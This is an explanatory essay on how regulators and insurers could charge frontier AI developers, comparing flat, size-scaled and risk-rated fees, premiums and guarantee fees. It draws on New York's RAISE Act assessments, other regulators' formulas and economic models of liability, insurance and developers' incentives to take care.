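# Flat and Risk-Rated Charges for AI Developers: Fees, Insurance Premiums and Safety Incentives

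## What is charged, and what flat and risk-rated mean

Governments and insurers charge firms in hazardous industries for permission to operate, the cost of supervising them, and protection against the harm they may do. Banks and nuclear plants have paid such charges for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are now starting to face them too. A charge can be the same for every firm, grow with the firm's size, or depend on how dangerous the firm is. The choice determines who pays for AI accidents and may affect how many happen.

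### Three payments, three purposes

A licence fee, or compliance fee, is a payment a firm must make when it applies, registers or files in order to operate lawfully. An assessment is a compulsory payment that shares a regulator's costs among the firms it oversees. The New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial firms, covers its whole budget with assessments.

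An insurance premium is the price of an insurer's promise to pay for certain losses. Most of the important losses from AI fall on people other than the developer, so the relevant product is liability insurance, which pays the claims of people the policyholder has harmed. The government can make the same kind of promise, typically for losses too large for private insurers, and charge a guarantee fee for it.

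It is hard to tell from these names what the money is for. It may just cover the regulator's costs, or it may build a fund to pay for later losses, as in deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits in the United States, points out that when a scheme collects premiums in advance, a bank that later fails has at least contributed to repaying its own depositors. The same premiums often cover the insurer's running costs too.

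The remaining purpose is to make danger expensive enough that firms reduce it, with revenue almost a by-product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a law article that applies insurance economics to AI developers, suggests that the government could charge risk-priced premiums for disasters that no commercial insurer would cover. Trout describes these premiums as in effect a Pigouvian tax, which makes a firm pay for the harm its activity does to outsiders. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, but the premium could still discourage the risk beforehand, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety work.

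The amount to charge depends on the purpose. A regulator that spends $20 million a year on five developers needs an average of $4 million from each, however much harm they might do. A loss fund needs enough to cover the payouts it expects, plus a margin for bad years. If the purpose is to change behaviour, the total matters less than how much a developer saves on the charge by making its work safer. A charge can therefore pay for the regulator and fill the fund without giving any developer a reason to be careful.

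### From flat to risk-rated

Suppose one developer has an expected annual harm of $10 million and another has one of $40 million. Expected harm is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible losses. The first developer's $10 million could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, or from a steady run of small losses. An insurer covering both developers in full would need $50 million a year, plus enough for its expenses and profit.

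A flat charge is the same for every payer, or for every payer in a broad class. Here, each developer pays $25 million a year. A risk-rated charge rises with the estimated expected harm from each payer, so the safer developer pays $10 million and the more dangerous one pays $40 million. The insurer collects the same total under both, but the flat charge in effect transfers $15 million a year from the safer developer to the more dangerous one. In *Risk-Based Pricing of Property and Liability Insurance*, Powell (2021) objects to this kind of transfer in car and home insurance. Some US states stop insurers from using accurate predictors of risk, so lower-risk customers pay more in order that higher-risk customers can pay less.

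A charge can fall anywhere between flat and fully risk-rated. *Insurance in the UK*, a guide from the ABI, the trade body for British insurers, describes a spectrum from premiums based on individual risk to a single premium for everyone, with different countries at different points along it.

A size-scaled charge rises with revenue, computing power or use, but not with how carefully the developer works. If the first developer has three times the revenue of the second and they split the $50 million by revenue, the first pays $37.5 million and the second $12.5 million, so the safer firm pays three times as much. This can be reasonable, since a larger firm usually has more chances to do harm, but the formula can also charge more to a firm that poses less risk overall. Real charges often combine equal and size-scaled parts. According to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should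 Know*, the New York department's assessment charges each cryptocurrency firm an equal share of the department's baseline costs, plus an amount that grows with the value of the firm's transactions and of the assets it holds for customers.

The word "flat" causes some confusion because deposit insurers use it for a flat rate, which makes the charge scale with a bank's size. India's deposit insurer has run what it calls a flat-rate system since 1962, most recently charging 12 paise per 100 rupees of deposits, according to Vikaspedia's *Risk Based Premium Framework for Deposit Insurance in India*. A bank with ten times the deposits therefore pays ten times the premium. The insurer has now told banks how it will introduce risk-based premiums, which would reward better-rated banks.

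The case for staying with a flat rate is mostly practical. *General Guidance for Developing Differential Premium Systems* (2005), from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), acknowledges that flat rates are easy to understand and administer, and most countries start with them. It objects that they ignore the risk a bank poses and that low-risk banks find them unfair. But it does not recommend risk rating everywhere, because a country with poor accounting or weak bank supervision may lack the information to do it properly.

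Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so an insurer has to estimate it, and risk rating takes two main forms depending on the evidence used. Feature rating sets the charge by observed characteristics and safeguards. For a bank, these might be its capital, the quality of its loans and its management. For an AI developer, they might include the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the results of outside testing and its preparations for an incident. Some deposit insurers use such information to calculate what IADI calls an expected-loss price, which combines the probability that a bank fails, the insurer's exposure to it, and the loss if it does. A bank with a 1% chance of failing in a year and $1 billion of insured deposits, a fifth of which the insurer would never recover, would owe $2 million for that year. IADI notes that most countries have had too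 few bank failures for insurers to calculate these inputs accurately.

Experience rating sets the charge by the payer's own past losses. *The Cost of Legal Restrictions on Experience Rating* explains that an insurer first prices a customer on the risk it can observe, then uses each year's claims to learn about the risk it could not. Past claims reveal very little about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose both developers in the example could cause only a $10 billion disaster, with a yearly chance of one in a thousand for the first and four in a thousand for the second. The probability of a clean record after ten years would be 99% for the first and 96% for the second.

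A charge can be called "risk-rated" and still respond weakly to real improvements. Its rating sensitivity is the share of an actual change in expected harm that shows up in the charge. If the second developer cuts its expected harm from $40 million to $30 million and its premium falls by $10 million, the sensitivity is one. If the premium falls by only $2 million because the insurer notices only some of the improvement, the sensitivity is one fifth. A fixed flat charge has a sensitivity of zero.

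People disagree about who should estimate the risk. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, which condenses a law review article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, favors insurers on the ground that government regulators have no general advantage in information and do not earn more for getting things right. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013) adds that insurers learn from their claims whether their prices were right. Learning from claims helps much less with a catastrophe that has not yet produced one.

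### Care, moral hazard and the limits of liability

Accident economists separate care, the precaution a firm takes per unit of work, from activity, the amount of risky work it does. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, uses the example of driving, where activity is the number of miles and care is how cautiously one drives each of them. An AI developer's activity would be the number of powerful models it trains and how widely it deploys them. Its care would be the testing, security and monitoring that go into each. A premium that depends only on size does not reward care itself, but Trout argues that it can restrain activity even if the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one.

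Insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that people have less reason to be careful once someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover at a flat premium saves no money by preventing an accident, although it may still fear for its reputation. Baker and Swedloff treat risk-based pricing as a direct remedy, since a policyholder who expects carelessness to raise next year's premium has a reason to be careful. Insurers also limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's operations, making certain safeguards a condition of cover, and sometimes refusing to pay when the customer has broken the terms.

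Every policy has a policy limit, the most the insurer will pay under it, and many have a lower limit for any single claim. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total for the breach. A low limit weakens moral hazard because the firm pays for losses above it.

That holds only if the firm can pay them. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and so is indifferent to the part it cannot pay. Suppose the first developer, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster, has $4 billion in assets. It can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is $4 million a year, not $10 million, and it will tend to spend too little on prevention. A compulsory, risk-rated premium on full cover would make it bear the other $6 million by charging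 for the whole expected loss in advance. The cover has to be compulsory because a firm has little reason to insure against a debt it would never pay.

The extent to which the leading AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout's 2025 article finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, because their assets are enormous and the commercial cover available to one company appears to be limited to less than $20 billion. It argues that insurance has more scope to correct the problem among smaller developers. Trout's 2026 essay adds that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investor confidence, would leave even the leaders unable to pay. Together, these positions imply that ordinary insurance would help least with judgment-proofness where the potential losses are greatest.

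Pricing also affects who takes part. A common price tends to attract the riskiest buyers and lose the safest, which is called adverse selection. At a flat $25 million, the first developer pays $15 million more than its expected harm, and if the scheme is voluntary it may well leave. The insurer then has only the second developer, and must charge it $40 million to break even. A large company can also avoid the common price by using a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Trout reports that Google and Microsoft already use captives. A captive's premium stays within the corporate group, so it puts little outside pressure on the parent.

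Insurers can respond with screening, which means offering firms a choice of terms that leads them to reveal how risky they are. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a US car insurer that let drivers accept a short period of tracking in exchange for a possible discount. Drivers who know they are careful have the most to gain from the offer, so the insurer learns something about drivers' risk from who accepts, even before the tracking starts. An insurer of AI developers might similarly offer a lower premium to those that admit inspectors.

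### Why the choice of charge matters now

Such charges were fairly theoretical for AI until recently. From 1 January 2027 New York will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering its AI safety law, under the statute published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). These are developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Private cover for AI catastrophes is scarce. In its filing to sell shares to the public, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. Some industry officials want the federal government to stand behind the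 liabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The government would then have to decide what, if anything, to charge for that guarantee.

Rating that price by risk could make AI development safer only if the charge falls when a developer takes more care, and not merely when it does less work. If developers are free to leave, the scheme must also keep the safest of them. Someone must be able to tell the $10 million developer from the $40 million one, largely by estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. The sums must also be big enough for the people who run the company to notice. The $30 million difference between the two developers in the example would be 6% of revenue for a firm at New York's $500 million threshold, but only 0.1% for a firm with revenue of $30 billion.

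## How regulators set fees, for AI developers and others

### New York's unfinished formula

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its "required share". The statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

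The Department of Financial Services must divide the law's costs pro rata, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. Revenue, computing power, number of users or hours of officials' time would all satisfy that requirement. The department might also argue that equal shares count as pro rata.

The choice matters a great deal to smaller developers. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. Suppose, for illustration, that this is the yearly cost and four developers of very different sizes share it.

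| Developer's annual revenue | Equal shares | Half equal, half by revenue | Entirely by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $2.6 million | $1.31 million | $19,000 |
| $5 billion | $2.6 million | $1.38 million | $155,000 |
| $30 billion | $2.6 million | $1.76 million | $930,000 |
| $300 billion | $2.6 million | $5.95 million | $9.3 million |

The smallest developer pays about 140 times as much under equal shares as under shares based on revenue. None of the charges in the table depends on how safely a developer works.

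The department already divides its costs among other industries, and its methods are the best available guide to how it might charge AI developers. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, splits the cost of regulating insurers in proportion to the premiums each one collected in New York the year before. For banks and cryptocurrency firms, it lets the superintendent who runs the department use whatever proportions seem "just and reasonable". Section 206 does not mention AI developers.

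The bank formula, set out in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, has two parts. The department calculates the average number of hours its examiners spend on banks of a similar size and type, and charges each bank in the group for that average. It then divides the remaining costs by size, measured by total assets for deposit-taking banks. A badly run bank that takes three times as much examiner time as its peers therefore pays the same for supervision as they do.

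Cryptocurrency firms pay an equal share plus an amount that grows with size, which the department sets by bands. It allocates half of its supervision hours by the value of the currency each firm holds for customers, and half by the number of transactions. Under the rule in Justia, on each measure the small firms as a group are assigned 5% of all the hours, the medium firms 15% and the large firms 30%, and the firms within a band split its hours equally. If the department spends 1,000 hours a year on supervision and three firms are in the large band for customer holdings, each pays for 100 hours on that measure. If one of them leaves, the other two pay for 150 hours each, even though neither has changed.

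Section 206 comes closer to a risk-rated charge, because it makes an insurer or a cryptocurrency firm bear the expenses of its own examinations. A firm in trouble would then pay more if the regulator sent more examiners. But the cryptocurrency rule appears to weaken this effect, because it splits the part of the charge that represents examination costs equally among firms. The RAISE Act has no comparable clause for AI developers.

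The department's AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is very new. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, started after an announcement in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A compliance guide published later that month by National Law Review tells developers they must make assessment payments but gives no amount or method. DIGIT does not appear to have published a formula by early December 2026.

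It can write one, since section 1429 lets it adopt rules to carry out the Act. The department set its formula for cryptocurrency firms by regulation in April 2023, according to Treliant's *New York State Department of Financial Services 23 NYCRR Part 102*, and bills those firms quarterly based on its estimated costs. Section 206 requires a correction once the department knows its actual costs. AI developers may well be billed in a similar way. If so, their first bills would be based on a guess about the costs of an office that is still hiring.

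Large developers will also pay for some work that other companies cause, because every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, whatever its revenue, but only the large ones pay an assessment. Their assessments may not cover all of the work, though. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, and it has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers.

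AI developers face a milder sanction for not paying than banks do. If a bank or insurer is 30 days late, the superintendent can suspend its licence, and the licence normally ends 90 days after notice of the suspension if it still has not paid. An AI developer that pays late faces a hearing and a penalty equal to the assessment it owes. The Act has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. The main threat to a developer is the ban on operating without paying, if the state is willing to enforce it.

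### Fees in proposals for AI

Proposals for federal AI regulation cover who should inspect developers in much more detail than what developers should pay. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, is one of the few to name a model for fees. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants the government to license advanced AI. Its brief suggests that fees from regulated firms could fund the new agency, as they help to fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and links to the FDA's programme for generic drugs.

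The generic-drug programme charges for each application and for manufacturing facilities. It also charges companies an annual fee in three tiers, based on how many approved generics they hold. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company with 20 or more approvals paid about $1.9 million, one with six to 19 paid 40% of that, and one with five or fewer paid 10%. These are size-scaled charges, and a company with a history of contaminated batches pays the same rates as one with a clean record.

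ControlAI wants three kinds of licence, which would make this model fairly easy to copy. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, data centres would need one above a certain computing speed, and companies that build applications on licensed models would need a third. Fees for these licences would depend on activity. A developer that trained two models would pay twice, which might make it reconsider the second, but testing the first more thoroughly would not reduce its fees.

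ControlAI also hopes that fees would encourage "prompt regulatory action". The FDA has such an arrangement, in which companies pay fees and the agency commits to targets for how quickly it reviews their applications. Speed is an odd goal for an agency whose main job would be to stop dangerous projects, because a regulator that depends on its applicants for money and has promised them quick reviews has some reason to avoid disappointing them.

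The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to protect inspectors from that kind of dependence in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law. Government staff would examine developers at first, and accredited private verifiers may join them later. Developers would pay for the private examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. The blueprint also caps the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. It includes no fee formula and does not specify who would supply the "dedicated funding" for the government's own examiners.

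Fees under ARI's plan could nevertheless rise with danger, because an incident or a whistleblower's report can trigger an extra examination, which would add to the developer's costs if the developer pays for it. In the plan's final phase, two verifiers would examine each developer in each of five areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer would then pay for at least ten examinations however well it behaved, so one more might add fairly little to the total.

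Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, bars payments to evaluators that depend on the results of their evaluations. The worry, like ARI's, is that an evaluator who earns more for a favourable verdict will tend to give one. A government could still use risk-rated charges under such a ban, charging a developer less after a good evaluation, provided that the evaluator was paid the same whatever the result.

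### How other regulators divide the bill

Drug companies pay the FDA much more to review a new medicine than a generic. In fiscal year 2026, a new-drug application with clinical data cost about $4.68 million, and one without cost half as much. The difference reflects the work involved in reviewing the application. The fee does not depend on how risky the drug is. A small company can get the fee waived on its first application.

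The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for work on a particular plant or application, at a rate of $318 in the 2025 fiscal year. It also charges every operating power reactor the same annual fee, recently above $5 million, regardless of the reactor's output or safety record. But a plant's hourly charges depend somewhat on its performance, because the commission sends inspectors back to plants where they have found serious problems and bills the owner for their time.

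Hourly billing is expensive for newcomers, whose unfamiliar designs take a long time to review. Congress responded in 2024 by lowering the rate for advanced reactor applicants, and the commission set it at $148 an hour from October 2025. An AI regulator that billed by the hour would probably face the same complaint, because a developer with a new safety method could pay more than a rival that used a familiar one, even if the new method were better.

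The most litigated example is the European Union's annual fee on the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge this fee to recover the cost of supervising them. The Commission divides the cost according to each service's average number of monthly users in the EU. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

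Under that cap, a company that makes no profit pays no fee, however many users it has and however much work it creates for the regulator, and the profitable companies make up the difference. Meta complained about this. A similar cap for AI developers would exempt any company whose spending on computers exceeds its income, which could easily include some of those building the most powerful models.

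Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court accepted that the companies could owe a fee, but ruled that the Commission should not have set its method for counting users in the individual decisions. Because the method was an essential part of the calculation, the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that the Parliament and member states can block. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct this.

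New York law is different, but the case is a warning for DIGIT. If DIGIT uses an invoice to set the basis for its pro rata shares, a developer that dislikes the result could easily argue that such an important choice should have been made by regulation.

Among these regulators, only the European Central Bank (ECB) puts a measure of risk directly into its fee formula. It supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects more than €600 million a year from the banking sector. Within each category of bank, it splits a tenth of the bill equally, with a reduction for the smallest of the large banks. It divides the other nine tenths by giving equal weight to each bank's total assets and its total risk exposure. Risk exposure counts riskier assets more heavily, so an unsecured business loan adds more to it than a government bond of the same value.

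Suppose two banks, each with assets of €100 billion, must share a bill of €10 million, and the first has a risk exposure of €30 billion and the second €60 billion. Each pays €0.5 million as an equal share and €2.25 million based on assets. The first also pays €1.5 million based on risk exposure, and the second pays €3 million. The totals are €4.25 million and €5.75 million, so the second bank pays about 35% more for twice the risk exposure.

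This penalty is modest and is meant to match each bank's fee to the work it is likely to create for its supervisors. The fee also depends on what a bank owns and little on how well it is run. An equivalent charge for an AI developer would depend on how dangerous its models' abilities are, with no allowance for the safeguards around them. Still, the ECB's formula shows that a regulator can recover only its costs and yet divide them partly by risk.

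### When a fee becomes a tax

All these formulas start with what the regulator spends, largely for legal reasons. Legislatures guard the power to tax. An agency can usually charge firms for the cost of regulating them, but if it collects more than that to raise money or pay for wider harm, a court may decide that it has imposed a tax without the legislature's permission.

The Federal Communications Commission tried to recover its costs by charging cable companies 30 cents a year for each subscriber. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the US Supreme Court interpreted the agency's general power to charge fees as limited to the value of a service to the company that receives it. Charging companies for benefits to the public would be closer to taxation, and the court did not want to assume that Congress had given the agency that power.

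Congress can let an agency set charges if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld charges on pipeline companies that paid for the government's pipeline safety programme. Congress had told the transportation department to base the charges on the length of a company's pipelines, the volume it carried, its revenue or some combination. The court held that this was enough guidance, whether the charges were called fees or taxes.

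New York's courts also limit what agencies can charge. In a 1976 case about a synagogue's zoning application to the village of Roslyn Harbor, the state's highest court held that regulatory fees must be reasonably necessary to the regulation they pay for. Since section 1428 authorises assessments only to defray the cost of administering the Act, the department almost certainly could not use it to bill developers for harm they might do. That would require a new state law.

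The boundary between a fee and a tax is less clear when a charge is meant to change behaviour. In *Sinclair Paint* (1997), California's supreme court decided that the state could charge companies whose products had exposed children to lead, and use the money to screen and treat the children. The charge comes close to a charge for harm, but the court treated it as a regulatory fee, partly because it might push companies towards safer products. In 2010, however, the state's voters approved Proposition 26, which counts most such charges as taxes, and a state tax needs a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The same risk-rated charge could therefore be a fee in one state and a tax in another. An insurance premium avoids some of this difficulty because the payer gets cover in return, but a government would still need clear authority to make developers buy it.

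The limit on the total also limits how much a developer can save by reducing harm, even when charges are proportional to expected harm. Suppose New York divided its $10.4 million in this way between the two developers from the previous section, whose expected annual harm is $10 million and $40 million. The safer one would pay $2.08 million and the more dangerous one $8.32 million. If the more dangerous developer then cut its expected harm to $30 million, its share of the total would fall from 80% to 75%, and its bill would fall to $7.8 million. It would save $520,000 for removing $10 million of expected harm, a rating sensitivity of about 5%.

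The reward is this small for two reasons. First, the regulator's budget is only about a fifth of the total expected harm, so even the full bill is too low. Second, the department must still collect the same amount, so the other developer has to pay whatever one saves. If both halved their risk at once, neither would save anything.

### What a flat fee does to developers

Equal shares would give developers no reward for extra care. If one of the four developers in the table spent $3 million on better testing, it would still owe $2.6 million. Competitors would also share the cost of investigating a developer's incidents. If DIGIT spent an extra $1 million investigating a serious incident at one developer, that developer would pay $250,000 and its three competitors would pay the rest. The state can also fine a developer that breaks the Act, but a developer can cause an investigation without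 breaking the Act.

A flat fee also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest payers. A fee of $2.6 million is 0.43% of revenue for the developer with $600 million, and less than 0.001% for the one with $300 billion. Few companies would leave New York over 0.43% of revenue. But if ten states each set up an office like DIGIT and charged the same amount, the smaller developer would owe 4.3% of its revenue, which might well affect its other spending, including on safety.

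The $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the fee but creates a jump for those that cross it. Suppose a fifth developer's revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million. If the developers split the cost equally, the fifth would go from paying nothing to owing $2.08 million, slightly more than its extra revenue. Each of the other four would save $520,000. If the department instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the fifth developer would owe only about $15,500.

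Few developers seem likely to hold back their growth to avoid even the larger sum. A company in this industry may pass the threshold in a few months, and it cannot easily stay below it by splitting up, because the Act counts the revenue of its affiliates. Passing the threshold also brings duties that could cost more than the fee, such as publishing a safety framework and sending DIGIT regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally.

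The more serious problem with the threshold is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory that built an extremely capable model and used it only for its own research would have nothing to sell, so it would pay no assessment in New York. But a large, profitable company would have to pay as soon as its small AI division trained a single model above 10^26 operations, even if that model was much less capable than the best ones.

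New York legislators have proposed a different threshold in the RAISE Act 2.0. The bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have not released a product, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). ARI's blueprint sets a lower spending threshold of $100 million on training AI models in the past year, together with the same 10^26 computing threshold as New York. A laboratory with no revenue might train a model above the computing threshold and spend $400 million a year on development, half of it on training. The current New York law would require it to report safety incidents but would not charge it an assessment, because it would not be a large frontier developer. Both proposals would cover it in full.

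A spending threshold would cover more of the right companies, but the fee would still jump at the threshold. If safety testing counts as development spending, a developer just below $1 billion could stay below it by testing less. The legislature could avoid this by excluding safety work from the total, but developers would then have a reason to label as much spending as possible "safety work."

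## How each kind of charge changes safety effort

Premiums and guarantee fees could be far larger than the fees that fund a regulator, because they pay for harm as well as for officials. Whether they make a developer more careful depends on how much the developer saves by becoming safer. Economists have a fairly simple model of this, which Shavell (1986) applied in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might do.

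### The basic model

A developer spends x dollars a year on care. This determines p(x), the chance that it causes a loss of L dollars that year. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)L

The total is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is how much one more dollar of care changes the chance of a loss.

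Suppose a package of safety measures would cost a developer $40 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. This would reduce expected harm from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society would gain $100 million a year for $40 million. But the developer compares the $40 million with its own savings, which depend on its assets and insurance.

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. A developer with $1 billion of assets and no insurance cannot lose more than those assets, A, so it minimises x + p(x)A. As long as A is less than L, the minimum satisfies −p′(x)A = 1. The package lowers the developer's chance of losing $1 billion by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million a year. The developer does not adopt it, and would do so only if it had more than $4 billion to lose.

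A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, gives a stronger incentive. If the courts treat the package as the required standard, a developer that adopts it is no longer liable. That saves the $1 billion developer $20 million a year, which is still less than the package costs, but any developer with more than $2 billion would now save money by adopting it. This advantage depends on the courts knowing what proper care is, which is probably difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

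If the developer has full insurance at a flat premium, P, its total cost is x + P. Care does not change P, so the developer spends nothing on it. The package no longer gains it even the $10 million. The insurer will expect this and charge at least 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. If the developer could prove that it had adopted the package, it could pay $100 million for insurance and $40 million for safety, saving $60 million a year.

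A premium that follows p(x) falls when the developer takes more care. The size of the drop depends on the rating sensitivity, s, and the developer's condition becomes −s p′(x)L = 1. With exact rating, s equals 1 and the condition is the same as society's, so the developer gains the full $100 million from the safety package and adopts it. If s is 0.3, the developer gains only $30 million and does not adopt the package, because adoption requires s to exceed 0.4.

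Real developers can choose among many levels of care, so weak rating will usually lead to too little care rather than none. With s at one half, a developer passes up any precaution that prevents less than two dollars of harm per dollar spent. With s at one fifth, that threshold rises to five dollars.

Trout notes that an insurer can misjudge a firm's risk and still give it the right reason to be careful, provided that the premium responds correctly to changes in care. An insurer that added $50 million to every premium would still charge this developer $100 million less for adopting the package. Overcharging might drive away customers who are free to leave, but it would not by itself make the rest careless.

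### Policy limits and richer developers

Few developers could buy $10 billion of cover. Suppose a policy has a limit of c dollars, and that after a disaster the insurer pays c and the developer pays the rest, as far as its assets allow. The developer then acts as if it had this much at stake:

s × c + min(A, L − c)

The term s × c is the part of the insurer's exposure that reaches the developer through its premium. The other term is the developer's own loss, which is the smaller of the uninsured harm and everything the developer owns. The package lowers the chance of a loss by one percentage point, so it is worth $40 million when the stake is $4 billion.

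With a $2 billion limit and exact rating, the $1 billion developer has $3 billion at stake. It would gain $30 million from the package, which is too little for it to act. The limit would have to be above $3 billion to change its decision. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that the premium comes out of the assets the developer could lose, which weakens the incentive, here by less than $1 million a year.

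An uninsured developer with more than $10 billion of assets, by contrast, would have to pay for the whole loss, so it gains $100 million from the package and adopts it even with no charge in place. Full cover at a flat premium removes that incentive. The table compares the two developers.

| Insurance | Yearly gain from the package with $1 billion of assets | Yearly gain with more than $10 billion |
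|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full cover, s = 0.3 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Full cover, exact rating | $100 million | $100 million |
| $2 billion limit, flat premium | $10 million | $80 million |
| $2 billion limit, exact rating | $30 million | $100 million |

The developer adopts the package if doing so gains it more than $40 million. A flat premium with a $2 billion limit does little damage to the rich developer's safety, because the developer still bears the other $8 billion of the loss. It would drop the package only if its flat-rate cover exceeded $6 billion.

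An insurer that covers the $1 billion developer can at least leave the developer's small stake in place. If a policy paid $9 billion only after the developer's own money was gone, the necessary sensitivity would fall from 0.4 to one third. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours this kind of cover.

### Charges that provide no cover

A licence fee or an assessment leaves the developer liable for everything it was liable for before. If the developer can pay for its accidents, a flat fee is therefore much less harmful to its safety effort than a flat premium.

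A large enough fee could still reduce a developer's care by using up its assets. *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk* (Boyd and Kunreuther, 1995) describes a similar problem with leaking fuel tanks, where the cost of cleaning up old pollution can leave a small firm with too little to lose from the next leak. Suppose an uninsured developer has $5 billion and adopts the package because it gains $50 million from doing so. If a court then makes it pay $2 billion for past harm, the package is worth only $30 million to the developer, which stops using it.

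A risk-rated tax without cover can have the opposite fault, leading developers to spend too much on safety. Suppose the government taxes every developer on its full expected harm and also leaves it liable for any damage. The rich developer would save $100 million in tax and $100 million in expected damages by adopting the package, so it would be willing to spend up to $200 million a year to prevent $100 million of harm. The government could avoid this by taxing only the harm that a developer could not pay for, which would be $9 billion of the possible loss for the $1 billion developer and nothing for the rich one. A tax on harm for which victims could never recover damages in court would not charge the developer twice.

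### When the insurer can observe care

The $1 billion developer would not buy full cover by choice. If it is uninsured and careless, it expects to lose $20 million a year. With exact rating, it would pay a total of $140 million for the premium and the package. Nine tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average result, never buys cover if the possible harm exceeds its assets. A risk-averse firm, which would pay extra to avoid a gamble, buys it only once its assets reach a critical level.

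The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how much care a firm takes and set its premium accordingly. If they can, Shavell finds that compulsory full cover leads every firm to take the efficient amount of care. If they cannot, firms take no care, even though most would have taken some without insurance to protect their own assets. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. It may then decide against extra inspections or better training that would not lower its premium. Without insurance, it might have paid for them, because it would have had $200 million to lose.

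Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking equipment than behaviour. An AI developer's insurer might easily confirm that model weights are on secure machines, but struggle to tell whether managers take a worrying test result seriously. It is hard to say whether insurers could measure enough of what affects safety.

If they could not, a government might do better to ban the insurance. A ban would keep the rich developer's whole $10 billion at stake, so it would keep using the package. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would weaken deterrence. But a ban would do nothing for the $1 billion developer, which has too little at stake even without insurance.

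The government could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. A minimum just above $4 billion would lead every uninsured developer in the example to adopt the package without inspections. But the rule would exclude the $1 billion developer even if its work were worth far more than the harm it was likely to cause. Shavell's 2005 article finds that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they cannot.

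Insurance requirements can also exclude people who cannot afford the premium. Shavell considers this a smaller problem for firms that can borrow against their expected profits. A developer with a valuable project could borrow to pay its premium, and if lenders refused, that might be a sign that the project was not worth the risk. But lenders can misjudge a new technology, so some worthwhile developers could still be excluded.

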